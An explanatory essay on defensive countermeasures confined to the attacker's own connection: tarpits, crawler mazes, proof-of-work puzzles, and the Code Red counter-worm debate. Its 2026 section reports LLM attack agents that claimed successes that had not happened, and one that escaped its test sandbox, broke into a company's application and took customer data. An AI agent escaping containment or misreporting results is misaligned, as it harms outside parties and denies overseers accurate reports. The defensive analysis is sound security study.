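# Countermeasures whose effects stay within the attacker's own interaction

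## What it means to confine a countermeasure to one interaction

A confined countermeasure defends against a computer attack only through replies to whoever opened the exchange, or through actions on the defender's own machines, and it stops when the other side leaves. Several old and common techniques work this way. A tarpit is a service that answers so slowly, or at such length, that the client wastes time and connections on it. A proof-of-work puzzle makes the client complete a demanding computation before the server will serve it. A honeypot is a decoy system with no legitimate use, and a sandbox is an isolated environment where hostile code can run without affecting anything outside. The alternative is to act against the machine that sent the attack, for instance by breaking into it, but that machine often belongs to someone who doesn't know it is attacking anyone.

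### Two answers to Code Red

Administrators had both options in August 2001. On August 4, a new worm called CodeRedII began to infect web servers that ran Microsoft's IIS software, according to *code red*, a history of the outbreak by CAIDA, a research group that measures internet traffic. A worm is a program that copies itself between machines without human help. CodeRedII exploited the same flaw as the previous month's Code Red worm. It also left a back door, a program named root.exe that ran any command a stranger sent to it in a web request.

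Two days later, in *more Code Red analysis*, a message to a security mailing list, Graham (2001) described what an administrator under attack could do. One possibility was to connect back to the infected machine and send a command through the back door, and Graham gave a one-line example that would shut down the machine's web service. In practice this had become difficult, because most of the machines that attacked him now refused visitors with the message that too many users were connected. He suspected that each re-infection used up another connection until nobody could get in, including anyone trying to use the back door.

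His other method needed no access to the infected machine. The worm ran many threads in parallel, and after sending its attack, each thread waited for the server either to answer or to close the connection. Graham altered his web server to recognise the attack and do neither, so the thread waited indefinitely and attacked nobody else. He was holding more than a hundred such connections, many of them over a day old. He had also written a small program, deredoc, that accepted connections on behalf of addresses where no machine existed, as the early tarpit LaBrea also did. He estimated that running it on an unused block containing one in every 256 internet addresses could almost completely halt the original Code Red, since every thread would reach the block within a few hours. He was not sure that this was still worth doing, because the worm had by then infected nearly every machine it could.

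Graham's server could hold only machines that had first connected to it, and if he switched it off, every thread it held went back to scanning. The back door, by contrast, accepted commands from anyone, on any machine where the worm had left it, whether or not that machine had ever contacted the person sending them. On 18 September another worm, Nimda, began to spread through those back doors, among other routes, according to CAIDA's *codered worms dataset*.

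Some programmers wanted to automate the intrusive option with a counter-worm, which would break into infected machines and repair them. In July, Bragg (2001) replied on the Bugtraq mailing list, denying that a beneficial worm could exist and asking how his correspondent would like to hear from a stranger who had just patched his computer. The code of two counter-worms, Code Green and CRclean, appeared on 1 September; *msblast.d and a review of defensive worms* (Meltzer, 2003) cites both postings. Neither programmer seems to have been eager to let his worm spread. Code Green came with a disclaimer of responsibility for any damage, and CRclean's author had deliberately broken his code before posting it, according to LinuxSecurity's *automatic patching will it make the world safe from worms*.

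Somebody released the Welchia worm in August 2003. It entered Windows machines through the same flaw as the Blaster worm, removed Blaster and installed Microsoft's patch. The US Navy and Marine Corps intranet had kept Blaster out with updated antivirus software and was still testing the patch when Welchia arrived. Route Fifty's *Welchia worm slows Navy's net to a crawl* (2003) reported that web services for 50,000 PCs slowed almost to a standstill. In Nextgov's *Attack of the worms* (2003), a Navy official called the effect "an unintentional denial-of-service attack". The article also reported that the Department of Veterans Affairs was affected.

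Three years later, Weaver and Ellis (2006) made the fullest case against counter-worms in *white worms don't work*. They traced the Navy's trouble to a faulty scanner in Welchia that flooded local networks, and they doubted that the worm was written with good intentions, since it opened its own back door. They also simulated a hostile worm spreading among 300,000 vulnerable machines, with an equally fast counter-worm released once 30 machines (0.01 per cent) were infected. In the median of 100 runs, the counter-worm saved less than 3 per cent of the victims. Even one released at the same time as the hostile worm would save only about half.

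### Capabilities that work on any target

A faster counter-worm might do better in that race, although Weaver and Ellis thought that attackers would copy any improvement. Their objection about control is harder to solve through engineering. A counter-worm's author cannot easily make it reach all the intended machines and no others. Weaver and Ellis considered a proposal to give such worms a map of permitted network addresses. But many organisations use the same private addresses internally, so a laptop could carry the worm into another organisation's network, where the map would still show every address as permitted.

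This objection rests on the general claim that destructive capabilities are target-agnostic, meaning that they work the same on whatever system someone points them at. Any discrimination between targets must therefore come from something other than the capability. Weaver and Ellis describe this difficulty without using the term.

An exploit for IIS selects its targets only by software and patch level. The right to attack a machine, if anyone has it, depends on who owns the machine, what they have done and what they have agreed to, and the exploit checks none of these. An exploit can also disrupt machines it cannot take over. CAIDA notes that in 2001 some devices which Code Red could not infect crashed or rebooted when an infected machine tried to send them a copy.

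Someone who holds a target-agnostic capability can limit whom it affects in three ways: by identity, by behaviour, or by position in the exchange.

Limiting a countermeasure by identity requires a list of whom it applies to. Denning and Strawser's *Active Cyber Defense*, a chapter on the ethics of defending networks, gives the example of blacklists. Defenders share the internet addresses of machines that send hostile packets, and service providers block those addresses. But an address doesn't reliably identify an attacker, and blocking it also stops any legitimate traffic that comes from it.

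Limiting by behaviour means reacting to what a client does. A login page may lock an account after three wrong passwords, or an intrusion prevention system may recognise hostile traffic and rewrite the firewall's rules to stop it. The harm from a mistake depends on the response. The best worm detectors that Weaver and Ellis knew of raised just over one false alarm a day. Defenders could tolerate that rate if each false alarm dropped someone's connection, but the result could be catastrophic if each one released a counter-worm.

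A countermeasure can select its target by position in the exchange, without a list or a judgement of conduct. A server's reply goes only to the party that opened the connection, provided the return address is genuine. Graham's altered web server used both position and behaviour, because it held only clients that had sent the attack. His deredoc program used position alone. It could answer anyone who contacted an unused address, because honest visitors had no reason to do so.

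Limiting a countermeasure by identity or behaviour is usually scoping by policy. The countermeasure could still affect anyone, and a rule or judgement about when to use it protects bystanders. Limiting it by position is scoping by structure, because the way the system is built and connected determines whom it can affect. Patch-management software is also limited by structure. Weaver and Ellis recommended it over counter-worms because it can update only the machines on which an administrator has installed it.

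### Initiator, attacker and principal

The initiator is identified by its position in the exchange, as the machine or program that opened it. The attacker (the person who carries out the attack) and the principal (the person or organisation the initiator acts for) may each be somewhere else.

With Code Red, the initiator was usually a web server whose owner was also a victim. Graham estimated that about a fifth of the probes from outside his own subnet had passed through address translation, a sign that the infected machines were behind firewalls, and large companies told him that the worm had penetrated deep into their networks. Denning and Strawser say that most attacks arrive through machines that someone has already compromised, which makes it hard to know whether the immediate source is itself a victim. The attacker can also be acting for someone else. In a case that came to light in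 2012, the Georgian government traced a long-running theft of its documents to a hacker in Russia and found on his computer written instructions from a handler about whom to target.

A defence that acts on the initiator therefore may or may not burden the attacker. Confinement limits the harm when the burden falls on someone else. When Graham held one of the worm's threads, the owner of the infected server lost very little, because the thread was doing nothing for the owner. The command through the back door would instead have taken down the owner's website.

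### A working definition

The term "confined countermeasure" and the definition below are new and have no standing in the literature. A countermeasure counts as confined if it meets three conditions:

1. It needs a request from the other side. The defender does not go looking for machines to act on.
2. It acts only on what the initiator commits to the exchange (time, connections, computation, attention or belief) or on the defender's own systems.
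3. It ends when the initiator leaves.

Requiring a request rules out counter-worms. It also rules out Graham's command through the back door, which would have opened a new connection in the opposite direction. Limiting what the defence may act on rules out strike-back, which is any countermeasure that changes, damages or takes control of a machine outside the defender's systems.

The requirement that the effect should end is harder to apply than it looks. The worm's threads could not leave Graham's server, because the worm's author had set no limit on how long they would wait, and the owner of the infected machine could free them only by restarting it. A harder case is an attacker who reads a false document and goes on believing it after disconnecting. The condition therefore has to apply to the defender's actions, which stop, and allow the attacker to leave with a mistaken belief.

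The closest established idea is "scope of effects", part of a framework that Dorothy Denning developed from military doctrine on air and missile defence. In *Framework and Principles for Active Cyber Defense*, Denning (2013) argued that active defence covers far more than hacking back, and that a wider view lets us distinguish its types and the legal and ethical issues each raises. The version she wrote with Strawser defines an active defence as any direct action against a specific threat and classifies it by four features: how far its effects extend, whether the owners of the affected networks consent, what type of effect it has (sharing information, collecting it, blocking, or pre-emptively disabling the source), and how much of it runs without human involvement. A defence is internal in scope if its effects stay within the organisation's own network and external if they reach other networks.

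Denning and Strawser use a network as the boundary for a countermeasure's effects, whereas the three conditions use an exchange. The results differ, as the following cases show. The last column applies Denning and Strawser's terms, though they classified only the Coreflood and Georgian operations themselves.

| Countermeasure | Needs a request | Acts only on what the initiator commits, or on the defender's systems | Ends when the initiator leaves | Scope of effects |
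|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeypot that only observes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Internal |
| Graham's held connection | Yes | Yes | Yes | External, read strictly |
| Command through the back door | No | No | No | External |
| Stop command to Coreflood machines | Yes | No | No | External |
| Georgian bait file with spyware | Yes | No | No | External |

The case closest to the boundary is Coreflood, a botnet (a network of infected computers under common control) with more than two million machines. In April 2011 a US court allowed the non-profit Internet Systems Consortium to replace the botnet's command servers with its own. When an infected computer contacted the new server for instructions, the server sent a command that stopped the malicious program. After a restart, the program ran again until it next contacted the server. Although the defenders only replied to computers that contacted them, their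 reply stopped a program on someone else's computer, so the operation falls outside the definition. This does not make it unethical. Denning and Strawser saw virtually no risk of harm in it, and most owners would presumably have welcomed it.

In the Georgian case, the government hid spyware in an archive and let the hacker steal it. The spyware then switched on his webcam and searched his computer. Denning and Strawser count the operation's effects as mostly internal because most of it took place on Georgian networks, where officials blocked connections and cleaned machines. They count the infection of the hacker's own computer as an external effect, and the spyware reached well beyond what he had committed to the exchange. The tests for confined and internal effects sometimes give different results. Graham's held connection is confined, although its effect, read strictly, is external. A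 permanent block on a client's address is internal in Denning and Strawser's sense but is not confined, because it outlasts the exchange that provoked it.

A related paper, *The deployment of attribution agnostic cyberdefense constructs and internally based cyberthreat countermeasures* (Rivera and Hare, 2014), combines attribution-agnostic defence with internally based countermeasures. An attribution-agnostic defence does not require knowing who the attacker is. It differs from a target-agnostic capability, which works on anyone. A policy brief from the think tank interface divides scope more finely, into the type, space and target of an effect.

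### Automated attackers in 2026

Many attackers in 2026 delegate the work to LLM agents. An LLM agent is a program in which a large language model plans and carries out actions with tools, such as a command line or a network scanner, and reads each result before choosing the next action. Because an agent reads a server's replies as text, it is vulnerable to prompt injection, in which text placed in its input makes it follow the instructions of whoever wrote that text.

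The best-known example is ARTEX, an open-source framework for penetration testing, the authorised practice of attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The GitHub user Autumn-27 published it on 26 July 2026. Help Net Security's *ARTEX goes from pentesting tool to attacker staple in three months* (2026) explains that the operator sets a goal, and the agents plan and carry out the steps towards it. Attackers began using it within weeks. The security company CrowdStrike found that a group with links to China had used it against more than 200 organisations in 11 days, with a human guiding the key decisions. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a successful break-in at only nine of them. By the time the author made the project closed-source in October, other users had copied the code more than 12,000 times.

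The internet-scanning company Censys counted 1,465 machines with an ARTEX console open to the public internet, according to Infosecurity Magazine (2026). About 650 of them were in two blocks of identically configured hosting, and the count does not separate attackers from authorised testers. Researchers at the security company Check Point found that the tool's agents ran large-scale attacks with little human input for a few hundred dollars, but still failed and reported successes that had not happened.

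Agents of this kind make scoping by policy harder. Help Net Security notes that blocking addresses achieves little because the agents keep changing the traits a defender might recognise them by. A person also has little time to weigh the evidence. In one case that Microsoft described, an agent went from searching GitHub for leaked passwords and keys to stealing data in five minutes. A defence that acts on whoever is at the other end of the connection does not have to recognise the attacker by stable traits or wait for a person to decide. Microsoft said that honeypots and decoys had reduced the attack traffic reaching real assets, but Help Net Security gives no figure.

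Automation also increases the number of attacks that have no hostile person or organization behind them. A security researcher was running benchmark tests with ARTEX when the agent escaped from its isolated test environment, broke into an internal sales application at the software company WorkOS and took customer data. The researcher came forward and deleted the data. If WorkOS had struck back, it would have hit the machine of someone who had not meant to attack anyone.

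## How tarpits hold an attacker's connection open

In the summer of 2001, Tom Liston, the programmer who wrote the LaBrea tarpit, faced the same choice as Graham. Code Red was constantly scanning his network, and most of the ways he could think of to stop it were illegal. Liston recalls in *LaBrea* that he decided he could at least slow the infected machines down. He was using only 20 to 30 per cent of his internet addresses, so a program could answer for the unused ones and keep the sender waiting, as Graham's deredoc did.

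Liston posted the idea to a mailing list at the end of July. Within days another reader of the list, Mihnea Stoenescu, tried it, using one computer to answer for a block of 256 addresses. About six infected machines a minute reached the block, and he estimated that they lost 15 minutes of scanning time for every minute that passed. Liston announced LaBrea in August.

### How LaBrea works

LaBrea starts by taking over an unused internet address. Machines on a local network deliver packets to each other by hardware address, a number that the manufacturer builds into each network card. When a packet arrives from outside, the router has to find the hardware address that matches the packet's destination internet address. It uses the Address Resolution Protocol (ARP), in which it broadcasts a request to the whole local network and the machine with that internet address replies. If no machine has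 the address, the router repeats the request a few times. LaBrea listens to these broadcasts and, when requests for an address have gone unanswered for three seconds by default, replies with an invented hardware address. The router then delivers packets for that internet address to LaBrea.

*Uncovering Network Tarpits with Degreaser* (Alt, Beverly and Dainotti, 2014) shows this exchange on a network running LaBrea. The router broadcast four requests about a second apart, and LaBrea replied a tenth of a millisecond after the fourth.

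The next packet to arrive is normally a request to connect. TCP, the protocol that carries web pages, mail and most other internet traffic, opens a connection with three packets. The client sends a request (SYN), the server accepts it (SYN/ACK), and the client confirms (ACK). Each request is addressed to a port, a number that identifies one service on a machine, such as 80 for the web. LaBrea accepts every request on every port the administrator has not excluded.

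LaBrea holds the connection open using the window, a field in every TCP packet that gives the number of bytes the packet's sender is ready to receive. The window normally prevents a fast machine from sending more data than a slow one can handle. In the recorded exchange, LaBrea accepted the connection with a window of 10 bytes, so the client had to stop after sending 10 bytes.

The original LaBrea ignored everything after that. The client kept resending its data until its operating system gave up, usually after some minutes. In September 2001 Liston added a persistent mode, which *LaBrea* (Haig, 2002) describes. When the first few bytes arrive, LaBrea acknowledges them with a window of zero. TCP then requires the client to keep the connection open and periodically send a small probe to check whether the window has reopened. LaBrea answers each probe with another zero window. Windows 95 and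 NT 3.51 eventually send one probe every four minutes, and the connection can last until someone shuts down one of the two machines.

Haig repeats Liston's figure of 1,215 bytes an hour for this traffic. The figure is presumably for one connection, since fifteen 41-byte probes and fifteen 40-byte replies total exactly 1,215 bytes.

The connection uses more resources on the client, because the client's operating system has to reserve memory and run timers for it. If the client tries to close the connection normally, LaBrea ignores the closing packet, and the operating system must keep its record of the connection until another timer runs out.

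LaBrea doesn't need to remember any connection. Each incoming packet contains the addresses, port numbers and sequence numbers needed for the reply, and the packet's type determines which reply to send. LaBrea accepts a connection request and answers a probe with a window of zero. Cook (2002), in *Tarpits for an Imperfect World*, an account of running LaBrea on a company network, mentions a refinement for Linux clients, which handle packets more strictly. LaBrea embeds information in the sequence number it sends them. The client must refer to that number in its later packets, so LaBrea gets the information back without having to store it.

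### What a timeout does to a tarpit

*LaBrea tarpit info and URL* (Leonard, 2001) forwarded Liston's announcement of LaBrea, which included some early measurements, to a mailing list for network operators. Liston had set up a tarpit of 50 addresses on an old Pentium computer. In a ten-minute sample, it received 54 connections, all to the web port that Code Red attacked, and held them for an average of 1 minute 41 seconds. A different scanner, running on Linux, stayed connected for 24 minutes and sent 170 bytes. Liston attributed the difference to Windows NT, on which Code Red ran and which gave up on unresponsive connections much sooner.

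To calculate how much tarpits slow a scanner, suppose it runs *n* threads and spends *t* seconds on an ordinary address, and a fraction *p* of all addresses are tarpits that hold a thread for *T* seconds. Each thread then spends an average of (1 − *p*)*t* + *pT* seconds per address, so the scanner covers *n* / [(1 − *p*)*t* + *pT*] addresses a second.

Without tarpits, a scanner with 100 threads that spends 1 second on each ordinary address covers 100 addresses a second. If 1 per cent of addresses are tarpits that hold a thread for 24 minutes (1,440 seconds), the average time per address rises to 0.99 + 14.4 = 15.39 seconds, and the rate falls to about 6.5 addresses a second. If the scanner abandons any connection after 5 seconds, the average is only 0.99 + 0.05 = 1.04 seconds, and the rate is about 96 addresses a second.

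| Time a thread spends in a tarpit | Average time per address | Addresses per second | Threads in a tarpit at any moment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (the scanner gives up) | 1.04 s | 96 | 5 |
| 101 seconds (Code Red in Liston's sample) | 2.00 s | 50 | 50 |
| 1,440 seconds (the Linux scanner) | 15.39 s | 6.5 | 94 |

If the scanner set no limit and the tarpits ran in persistent mode, every thread would eventually hang. Each would reach a tarpit after 100 addresses on average, so together they would cover about 10,000 addresses before the scan stopped.

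The tarpit's effect therefore depends mostly on the time limit that the attacker chooses. A time limit is easy to add to a scanner and in this example recovers almost all of the lost speed, so tarpits work best against programs whose authors did not expect them. Without a time limit, the attacker could compensate by running about 1,540 threads instead of 100, since a waiting thread uses little except memory.

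A time limit frees an attacker from a tarpit only if it applies to the whole exchange. A limit on the time taken to connect doesn't help against LaBrea, which accepts connections almost at once, and a limit on silence doesn't help against a tarpit that sends a few bytes every so often. *Endlessh* (Wellons, 2019) gives a short program that answers web requests with an endless series of header lines, one every five seconds. Wellons had yet to see the download tool curl give up on it with default settings, but curl's option for a maximum total time worked.

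The slowdown also depends on the share of addresses that are tarpits. To halve the speed of a scanner with a five-second limit, tarpits would have to occupy a quarter of all addresses, which is feasible inside one network but not across the internet. If three quarters of a network's addresses were tarpits, as Liston's unused ones could have been, the same scanner would cover only 25 addresses a second. The real gain would be smaller, because the calculation assumes that an address without a tarpit takes 1 second, and an empty address that never answers can also keep a scanner waiting.

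Some malware has flaws that let a tarpit hold it for longer than its author intended. Walla and Rossow's *MALPITY* proposed finding such flaws automatically and exploiting them to slow the malware's spread, without seizing any of the attacker's servers. Griffioen's *Could you clean up the Internet with a Pit of Tar?* identified one in the scanning routine of Mirai, malware that takes over routers and other poorly protected devices. A single tarpit trapped thousands of infected devices. The study concluded that a few thousand tarpits could contain the malware, with no measurable harm to the compromised routers or to internet providers. That estimate depends on the flaw, and a later version of Mirai without it would escape.

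### Slow mail servers and Endlessh

Email tarpits are older than LaBrea. Cook traces the idea to the early years of spam, when commercial senders sent huge mailings through other people's mail servers. An administrator could program the server to watch for a sign of spam, such as a fiftieth recipient on one message, and then delay each reply a little longer than the last. The spammer's software received replies suggesting that the server was busy, and often waited. Messages with few recipients went through at normal speed. Because this type of tarpit responds to sending behaviour, a large but legitimate mailing could also trigger it.

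Endlessh, which Wellons wrote in 2019, imitates a server for SSH, the usual protocol for logging in to a remote machine. An SSH connection begins with each side sending a line that identifies its software, but the standard allows the server to send any number of other lines first. Endlessh sends a line of random characters every ten seconds, which keeps the client from timing out, and never sends the identification. It contains no cryptography because encryption would begin only after the identification.

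Wellons moved his real SSH server to another port and put Endlessh on port 22, where attackers look first. At the time of writing, it was holding 27 clients, a few of which had been connected for weeks. During one spike, it held 1,378 clients at once for about 20 hours.

Unlike LaBrea, Endlessh leaves TCP to the operating system, which has to keep a record of every connection. Endlessh adds 78 bytes per client, so the 1,378 clients took up about 107 kilobytes of its own memory. Wellons avoided the simplest design, a separate process for each client, because an attacker who knew about it could exhaust the server by opening many connections. He considered imitating a bad network at the TCP level to hide that the delay was artificial, but saw no need. The attackers he encountered either had a hard timeout, which would also defeat the imitation, or were so unsophisticated that the existing program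 could hold them.

### Mazes for web crawlers

A crawler is a program that downloads web pages and follows the links on them. Cook described mazes for crawlers as early as 2002, when the targets were crawlers that collected email addresses for spammers. Each page in the maze linked to more pages like it, and some sites also sent the pages very slowly.

The idea returned in January 2025 with Nepenthes, a free program aimed at crawlers that gather training data for language models. Some companies ignore robots.txt, the file website owners use to ask crawlers to keep out, as 404 Media reported in *Developer creates infinite maze to trap AI crawlers in*. Nepenthes generates random pages, but the same address always produces the same page, so they look like ordinary stored files. It deliberately delays each page. The delay wastes the crawlers' time and stops them from bogging down the server,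 according to the developer's description, quoted by OSNews in *Nepenthes*. The program can optionally fill the pages with nonsense that might spoil the training data.

Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for other organisations' websites, followed in March with *Trapping misbehaving bots in an AI Labyrinth* (2025). AI crawlers were sending more than 50 billion requests a day to its network, just under 1 per cent of all web requests it saw. Cloudflare had found that blocking a crawler alerted its operator, who then changed tactics. When Cloudflare detects crawling it considers unauthorised, the Labyrinth adds links that human visitors can't see. These lead to pages that a language model wrote in advance, containing accurate information unrelated to the website. The announcement gives no figure for the time or computing power that crawlers lost.

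Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports that Nagy, who created a similar program called Iocaine, claimed it had immediately eliminated about 94 per cent of bot traffic to his site. This is his own report about one site, and it measures traffic, not how long the maze delayed any crawler.

Critics doubted that mazes would use little computing power or trap only AI crawlers. OSNews warned that Nepenthes puts a constant load on the server's processor because it attracts crawlers by giving them what they are looking for. It also traps search engines, so a site that uses it will disappear from search results. The Linux news site LWN, which had not tried a maze, saw the same risk. According to UNU's *Beyond robot txt*, OpenAI's crawler had reportedly escaped from Nepenthes.

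*Feeding the Crawlers* (Silvers, 2026), a July 2026 talk to an internet measurement group, provided much better data on crawlers in a maze. Silvers ran a website with a practically infinite number of pages for an invented company, served every page as fast as he could and blocked nobody. In five months the site answered a billion requests for about 969 million different addresses. Alibaba's crawler accounted for 248 million of them, OpenAI's GPTBot for 151 million and Anthropic's ClaudeBot for 63 million.

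So crawlers from large companies were still downloading millions of pages from an endless site in 2026. If GPTBot did escape from Nepenthes, it may have reacted to the delay rather than to the endless links, but nobody seems to have tested that. Silvers's experiment doesn't show how crawlers respond to delay, because he added none.

This example does support the warning about server load. Traffic peaked at about 1,500 requests a second and 1.5 gigabits a second before compression, and Alibaba's crawler overwhelmed the server at one point. Each page took about 10 milliseconds, so the server was handling only about 15 requests at once, even at the peak. A ten-second delay at the same rate would have held 15,000 connections open. A delay protects the server only if the crawler limits its connections to each site and therefore slows down.

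To escape a maze that serves every page promptly, a crawler needs a limit on the number of pages it takes from one site, because a time limit on each request won't help. Silvers suspects that many crawlers have such a quota, because spreading his pages over subdomains (such as archives-1991 and archives-2007) appeared to increase the traffic from some of them. Sixteen of these subdomains each received between 9.3 and 10.5 million requests. These similar totals are consistent with a quota per site, although near-identical archives might attract equal traffic anyway. If he is right, a maze's owner can get round the quota by adding subdomains, which cost very little.

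### How attackers recognise tarpits

An attacker who can identify a tarpit in a few packets doesn't need to wait for a timeout. Alt and colleagues built a program called Degreaser that identifies tarpits using two to six packets per address. It checks for two traits shared by LaBrea and a similar extension for the Linux firewall. Both accept connections with a tiny window, by default 10 bytes for LaBrea and 5 bytes for the extension, and both leave out the TCP options, which are extra settings that operating systems normally exchange when a connection opens. In samples of real traffic from an internet exchange and a university department, about 99.7 per cent of connections began with a window above 512 bytes, and no more than 0.5 per cent lacked options.

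If the window is below 20 bytes and the options are missing, Degreaser sends further packets. If the reply suggests LaBrea, for example, Degreaser sends slightly less data than the window allows. A real server would acknowledge the data, but LaBrea does not respond. A probe for a zero window then shows whether LaBrea is running in persistent mode.

In May 2014 Alt and colleagues used Degreaser to probe about 20 million addresses, at least one in every block of 256 on the public internet, and found 1,451 that behaved like tarpits. They then searched the surrounding addresses and found more than 215,000 fake machines across 107 networks in 29 countries. Universities owned 51 of the networks. Degreaser made no mistakes in the laboratory, but its error rate on the open internet is unknown. Only one network owner confirmed running LaBrea, and many of the suspected tarpits did not match the default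 configuration of either known program.

The researchers also suggested improvements to tarpits. Adding TCP options would be easy. Disguising the window is harder, because the small window holds the connection open. A tarpit could start with a normal window and shrink it over several packets, but it would then have to store state for each connection until the window reached zero. This would sacrifice part of LaBrea's main advantage, which is that it needs almost no memory to hold a client. Shing (2016) worked on the problem in a master's thesis at the Naval Postgraduate School, starting from the signatures that Degreaser had exposed.

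### What a tarpit costs the defender

A tarpit needs little computing power. In Cook's 2002 trial, LaBrea created about a thousand fake machines and handled a million packets and connection attempts a day, using 2 per cent of the computer's processor and about 1,500 bytes a second of network capacity. The logs grew by 100 megabytes a day, which was probably the largest technical burden.

Most of Cook's trouble came from the way LaBrea claims addresses. In an early test it took over an address belonging to one of his routers. Later, new computers could not join the network because the server that assigned addresses first checked that each one was free, and LaBrea was answering for all of them. The monitoring software began to report that machines that were switched off were working again. Cook also realised that if an important server crashed, LaBrea might take its address and hold open the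 connection of every employee's computer that tried to reach it. He advised listing all critical machines for LaBrea to ignore before leaving it to run unattended.

In *LaBrea Makes Life Sticky for Net Worms*, a review for the trade magazine eWeek, Rapoza (2001) reported that LaBrea caught 32 potential worm attacks in 35 minutes without slowing the network. It also released an address when a legitimate machine requested it, though according to the program's documentation it might not always do so.

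It is less clear whether Cook's tarpit made his network safer. Daily activity fell from about a million events to under 400,000 by the start of the second week and stayed there for two more weeks. He suspected some people had stopped scanning his addresses, but he had no earlier records to compare with, and the traffic might have fallen anyway.

### Tarpits and the three conditions

LaBrea meets the three conditions for a confined countermeasure almost completely. It contacts an outside machine only after that machine has sent it a packet. It then ties up the time, memory and threads that the client has committed to the connection. When the client gives up, LaBrea has nothing to undo, and any remaining connection state is in the client's own operating system, which soon discards it.

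Defenders can also use a tarpit's logs beyond the interaction itself. Cook hoped to install an add-on that could format LaBrea's records for DShield, a site that collects reports of attacks. With AI Labyrinth, Cloudflare assumes that no person would follow four links into the maze, so it treats any visitor who does as a probable bot and adds it to a list of known offenders. The maze affects a crawler only during its visit, but the listing remains afterward and can affect how Cloudflare treats the same crawler on other customers' sites.

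The conditions limit what a tarpit can do to a client, and the tarpit's location largely determines which clients it holds. Leonard (2001), in *Right way to gum up CodeRed (I think)*, advised giving LaBrea unassigned, unadvertised addresses, where location alone selects the targets, as with deredoc. Endlessh comes close to this, although a person might reasonably expect a real SSH server on port 22. A mail tarpit and AI Labyrinth run on services that legitimate users need, so they rely on rules for recognising abuse, which is scoping by policy. Nepenthes has no such rule and holds any crawler that enters.

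Some legitimate traffic also reaches unused addresses. The fake machines that Alt and colleagues found had also misled academic researchers surveying the internet, who recorded some of those networks as fully occupied. In Cook's network, the address server and the monitoring software had good reasons to contact unused addresses. He put both on a list of exceptions, so even this tarpit depended a little on policy to limit whom it affected.

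## How proof-of-work makes a client pay before it is served

A server using proof-of-work fulfills a client's request, or moves it up the queue, only after receiving the correct solution to a puzzle. The puzzle takes a lot of computation to solve and very little to check. An attacker can make up for most of the time lost in a tarpit by running more threads, but extra threads don't help with the puzzle once the client's processor is fully occupied.

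The idea of proof-of-work comes from Dwork and Naor's *Pricing via Processing or Combatting Junk Mail* (1993). They proposed that anyone who wanted to use a shared resource, such as somebody's inbox, should first compute a "moderately hard, but not intractable" function.

One proposed puzzle was to extract a square root modulo a large prime. The recipient checks the answer by squaring it, which takes one multiplication, while the sender needs roughly one multiplication for each binary digit of the prime. If the prime has 1,000 binary digits, the sender does about a thousand times as much work. A longer prime makes the problem harder, but it also slows down the check.

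### The hash puzzle

Hashcash, which Adam Back invented independently and published in 1997, uses a cryptographic hash function, which turns any input into a fixed-length string of bits that looks random. Nobody knows a much better way to find an input whose hash has a particular pattern than trying one input after another. The client adds a number to a given text and computes the hash, changing the number until the hash begins with *k* zero bits.

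Each attempt succeeds with a probability of 1 in 2^*k*. The client therefore needs 2^*k* hashes on average, and the server needs one to check the result, as the blog post *What is proof-of-work?* (2018) explains. Adding one to *k* doubles the client's work without changing the server's. About one client in 20 will need more than three times the average number of hashes.

The following table gives average solving times for three machines, with illustrative speeds.

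| Zero bits (*k*) | Average number of hashes | Old phone (100,000 a second) | Browser (1 million a second) | Attacker's machine (100 million a second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 0.7 s | 0.07 s | 0.0007 s |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | 10 s | 1 s | 0.01 s |
| 24 | 16,777,216 | 168 s | 17 s | 0.17 s |
| 27 | 134,217,728 | 22 min | 134 s | 1.3 s |

With *k* = 20, the browser needs about one second and the attacker's machine about a hundredth of a second. An honest visitor with an old phone waits a thousand times as long as the attacker for the same page. Raising the difficulty doesn't change this ratio. Setting *k* to 27 would delay the attacker's machine by just over a second, but an ordinary browser would then need more than two minutes. The puzzle favours honest visitors only because they need a few solutions and an attacker usually needs a great many.

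Some puzzles narrow the gap between devices by making the client read large amounts of memory, because memory speeds vary less than processor speeds. *"Proof-of-Work" Proves Not to Work* (Laurie and Clayton, 2004) reports that a computation that took ten seconds on a fast PC of the time could take an hour or more on a Palm Pilot, an early handheld computer. The best memory-based puzzles had cut the difference between the slowest and fastest machines to a factor of four.

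Each solution must also be valid for only one request, or a spammer could solve one puzzle and attach the answer to a million emails. In Hashcash, the string to be hashed includes the recipient's address and the time, and the recipient rejects any string that is too old or has arrived before. Email needs this because the sender usually has no live connection to the recipient and can't ask for a puzzle. A server that is already connected to a client can send it a new puzzle.

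### Puzzles for an overloaded server

Juels and Brainard (1999), in *Client Puzzles*, applied the idea to servers under attack. They compared the attack to a saboteur phoning a restaurant and booking every table under a false name. The online equivalent is SYN flooding, which hit the internet provider Panix in September 1996. The attacker sends a server many requests to open a TCP connection. The server reserves a little memory for each one, accepts it and waits for a confirmation that never comes. When the memory is full, the server must turn away genuine clients.

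With client puzzles, an overloaded server replies to each request with a puzzle and reserves memory only for clients that solve it. The server can make the puzzles harder as an attack grows and stop sending them when the attack ends, so clients do no extra work in normal times. *Cryptographic countermeasures against connection depletion attacks* (Juels and Brainard, 2007), a patent on the method, includes a time limit for the solution, because otherwise an attacker could save up solutions and use them all at once. An attacker who forges the return address on the requests never receives the puzzles, so cannot solve them.

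Client puzzles remained mostly a research topic for more than two decades. Lee, Kim and Kang (2025), in *Onions Got Puzzled*, attribute this partly to the burden on legitimate users. A delay of a few seconds is frustrating on a video or shopping site and can make an online game unplayable, so most operators would rather pay for other defences than make their users wait.

### Why a single price for email fails

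Laurie and Clayton set out to calculate how hard an email puzzle would have to be to stop spam. Using industry estimates for mid-2004, they put daily volume at about 25 billion legitimate and 47 billion spam emails. After leaving out mailing lists, which they assumed would need an exemption, they found that the average computer sent about 60 legitimate emails a day.

Laurie and Clayton first worked out how long a puzzle must take to make spam unprofitable. A spammer's computer cost up to a dollar a day in equipment, electricity and connection charges, and they assumed the spammer would want to earn another dollar from it. Spammers had once charged advertisers as much as 0.1 cents per email, and Laurie and Clayton thought this price could return if spam became harder to send. At that price, a computer brings in two dollars a day by sending 2,000 emails. To keep it from sending more, each puzzle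 must take at least 86,400 / 2,000 = 43.2 seconds, since a day has 86,400 seconds.

Spammers often used other people's infected computers, which cost them almost nothing. Laurie and Clayton considered one or more spammers with a million such machines. Reducing spam to 1 per cent of legitimate email would mean 250 million spam emails a day, or 250 from each machine. To hold each machine to that rate, the puzzle would have to take 346 seconds per email.

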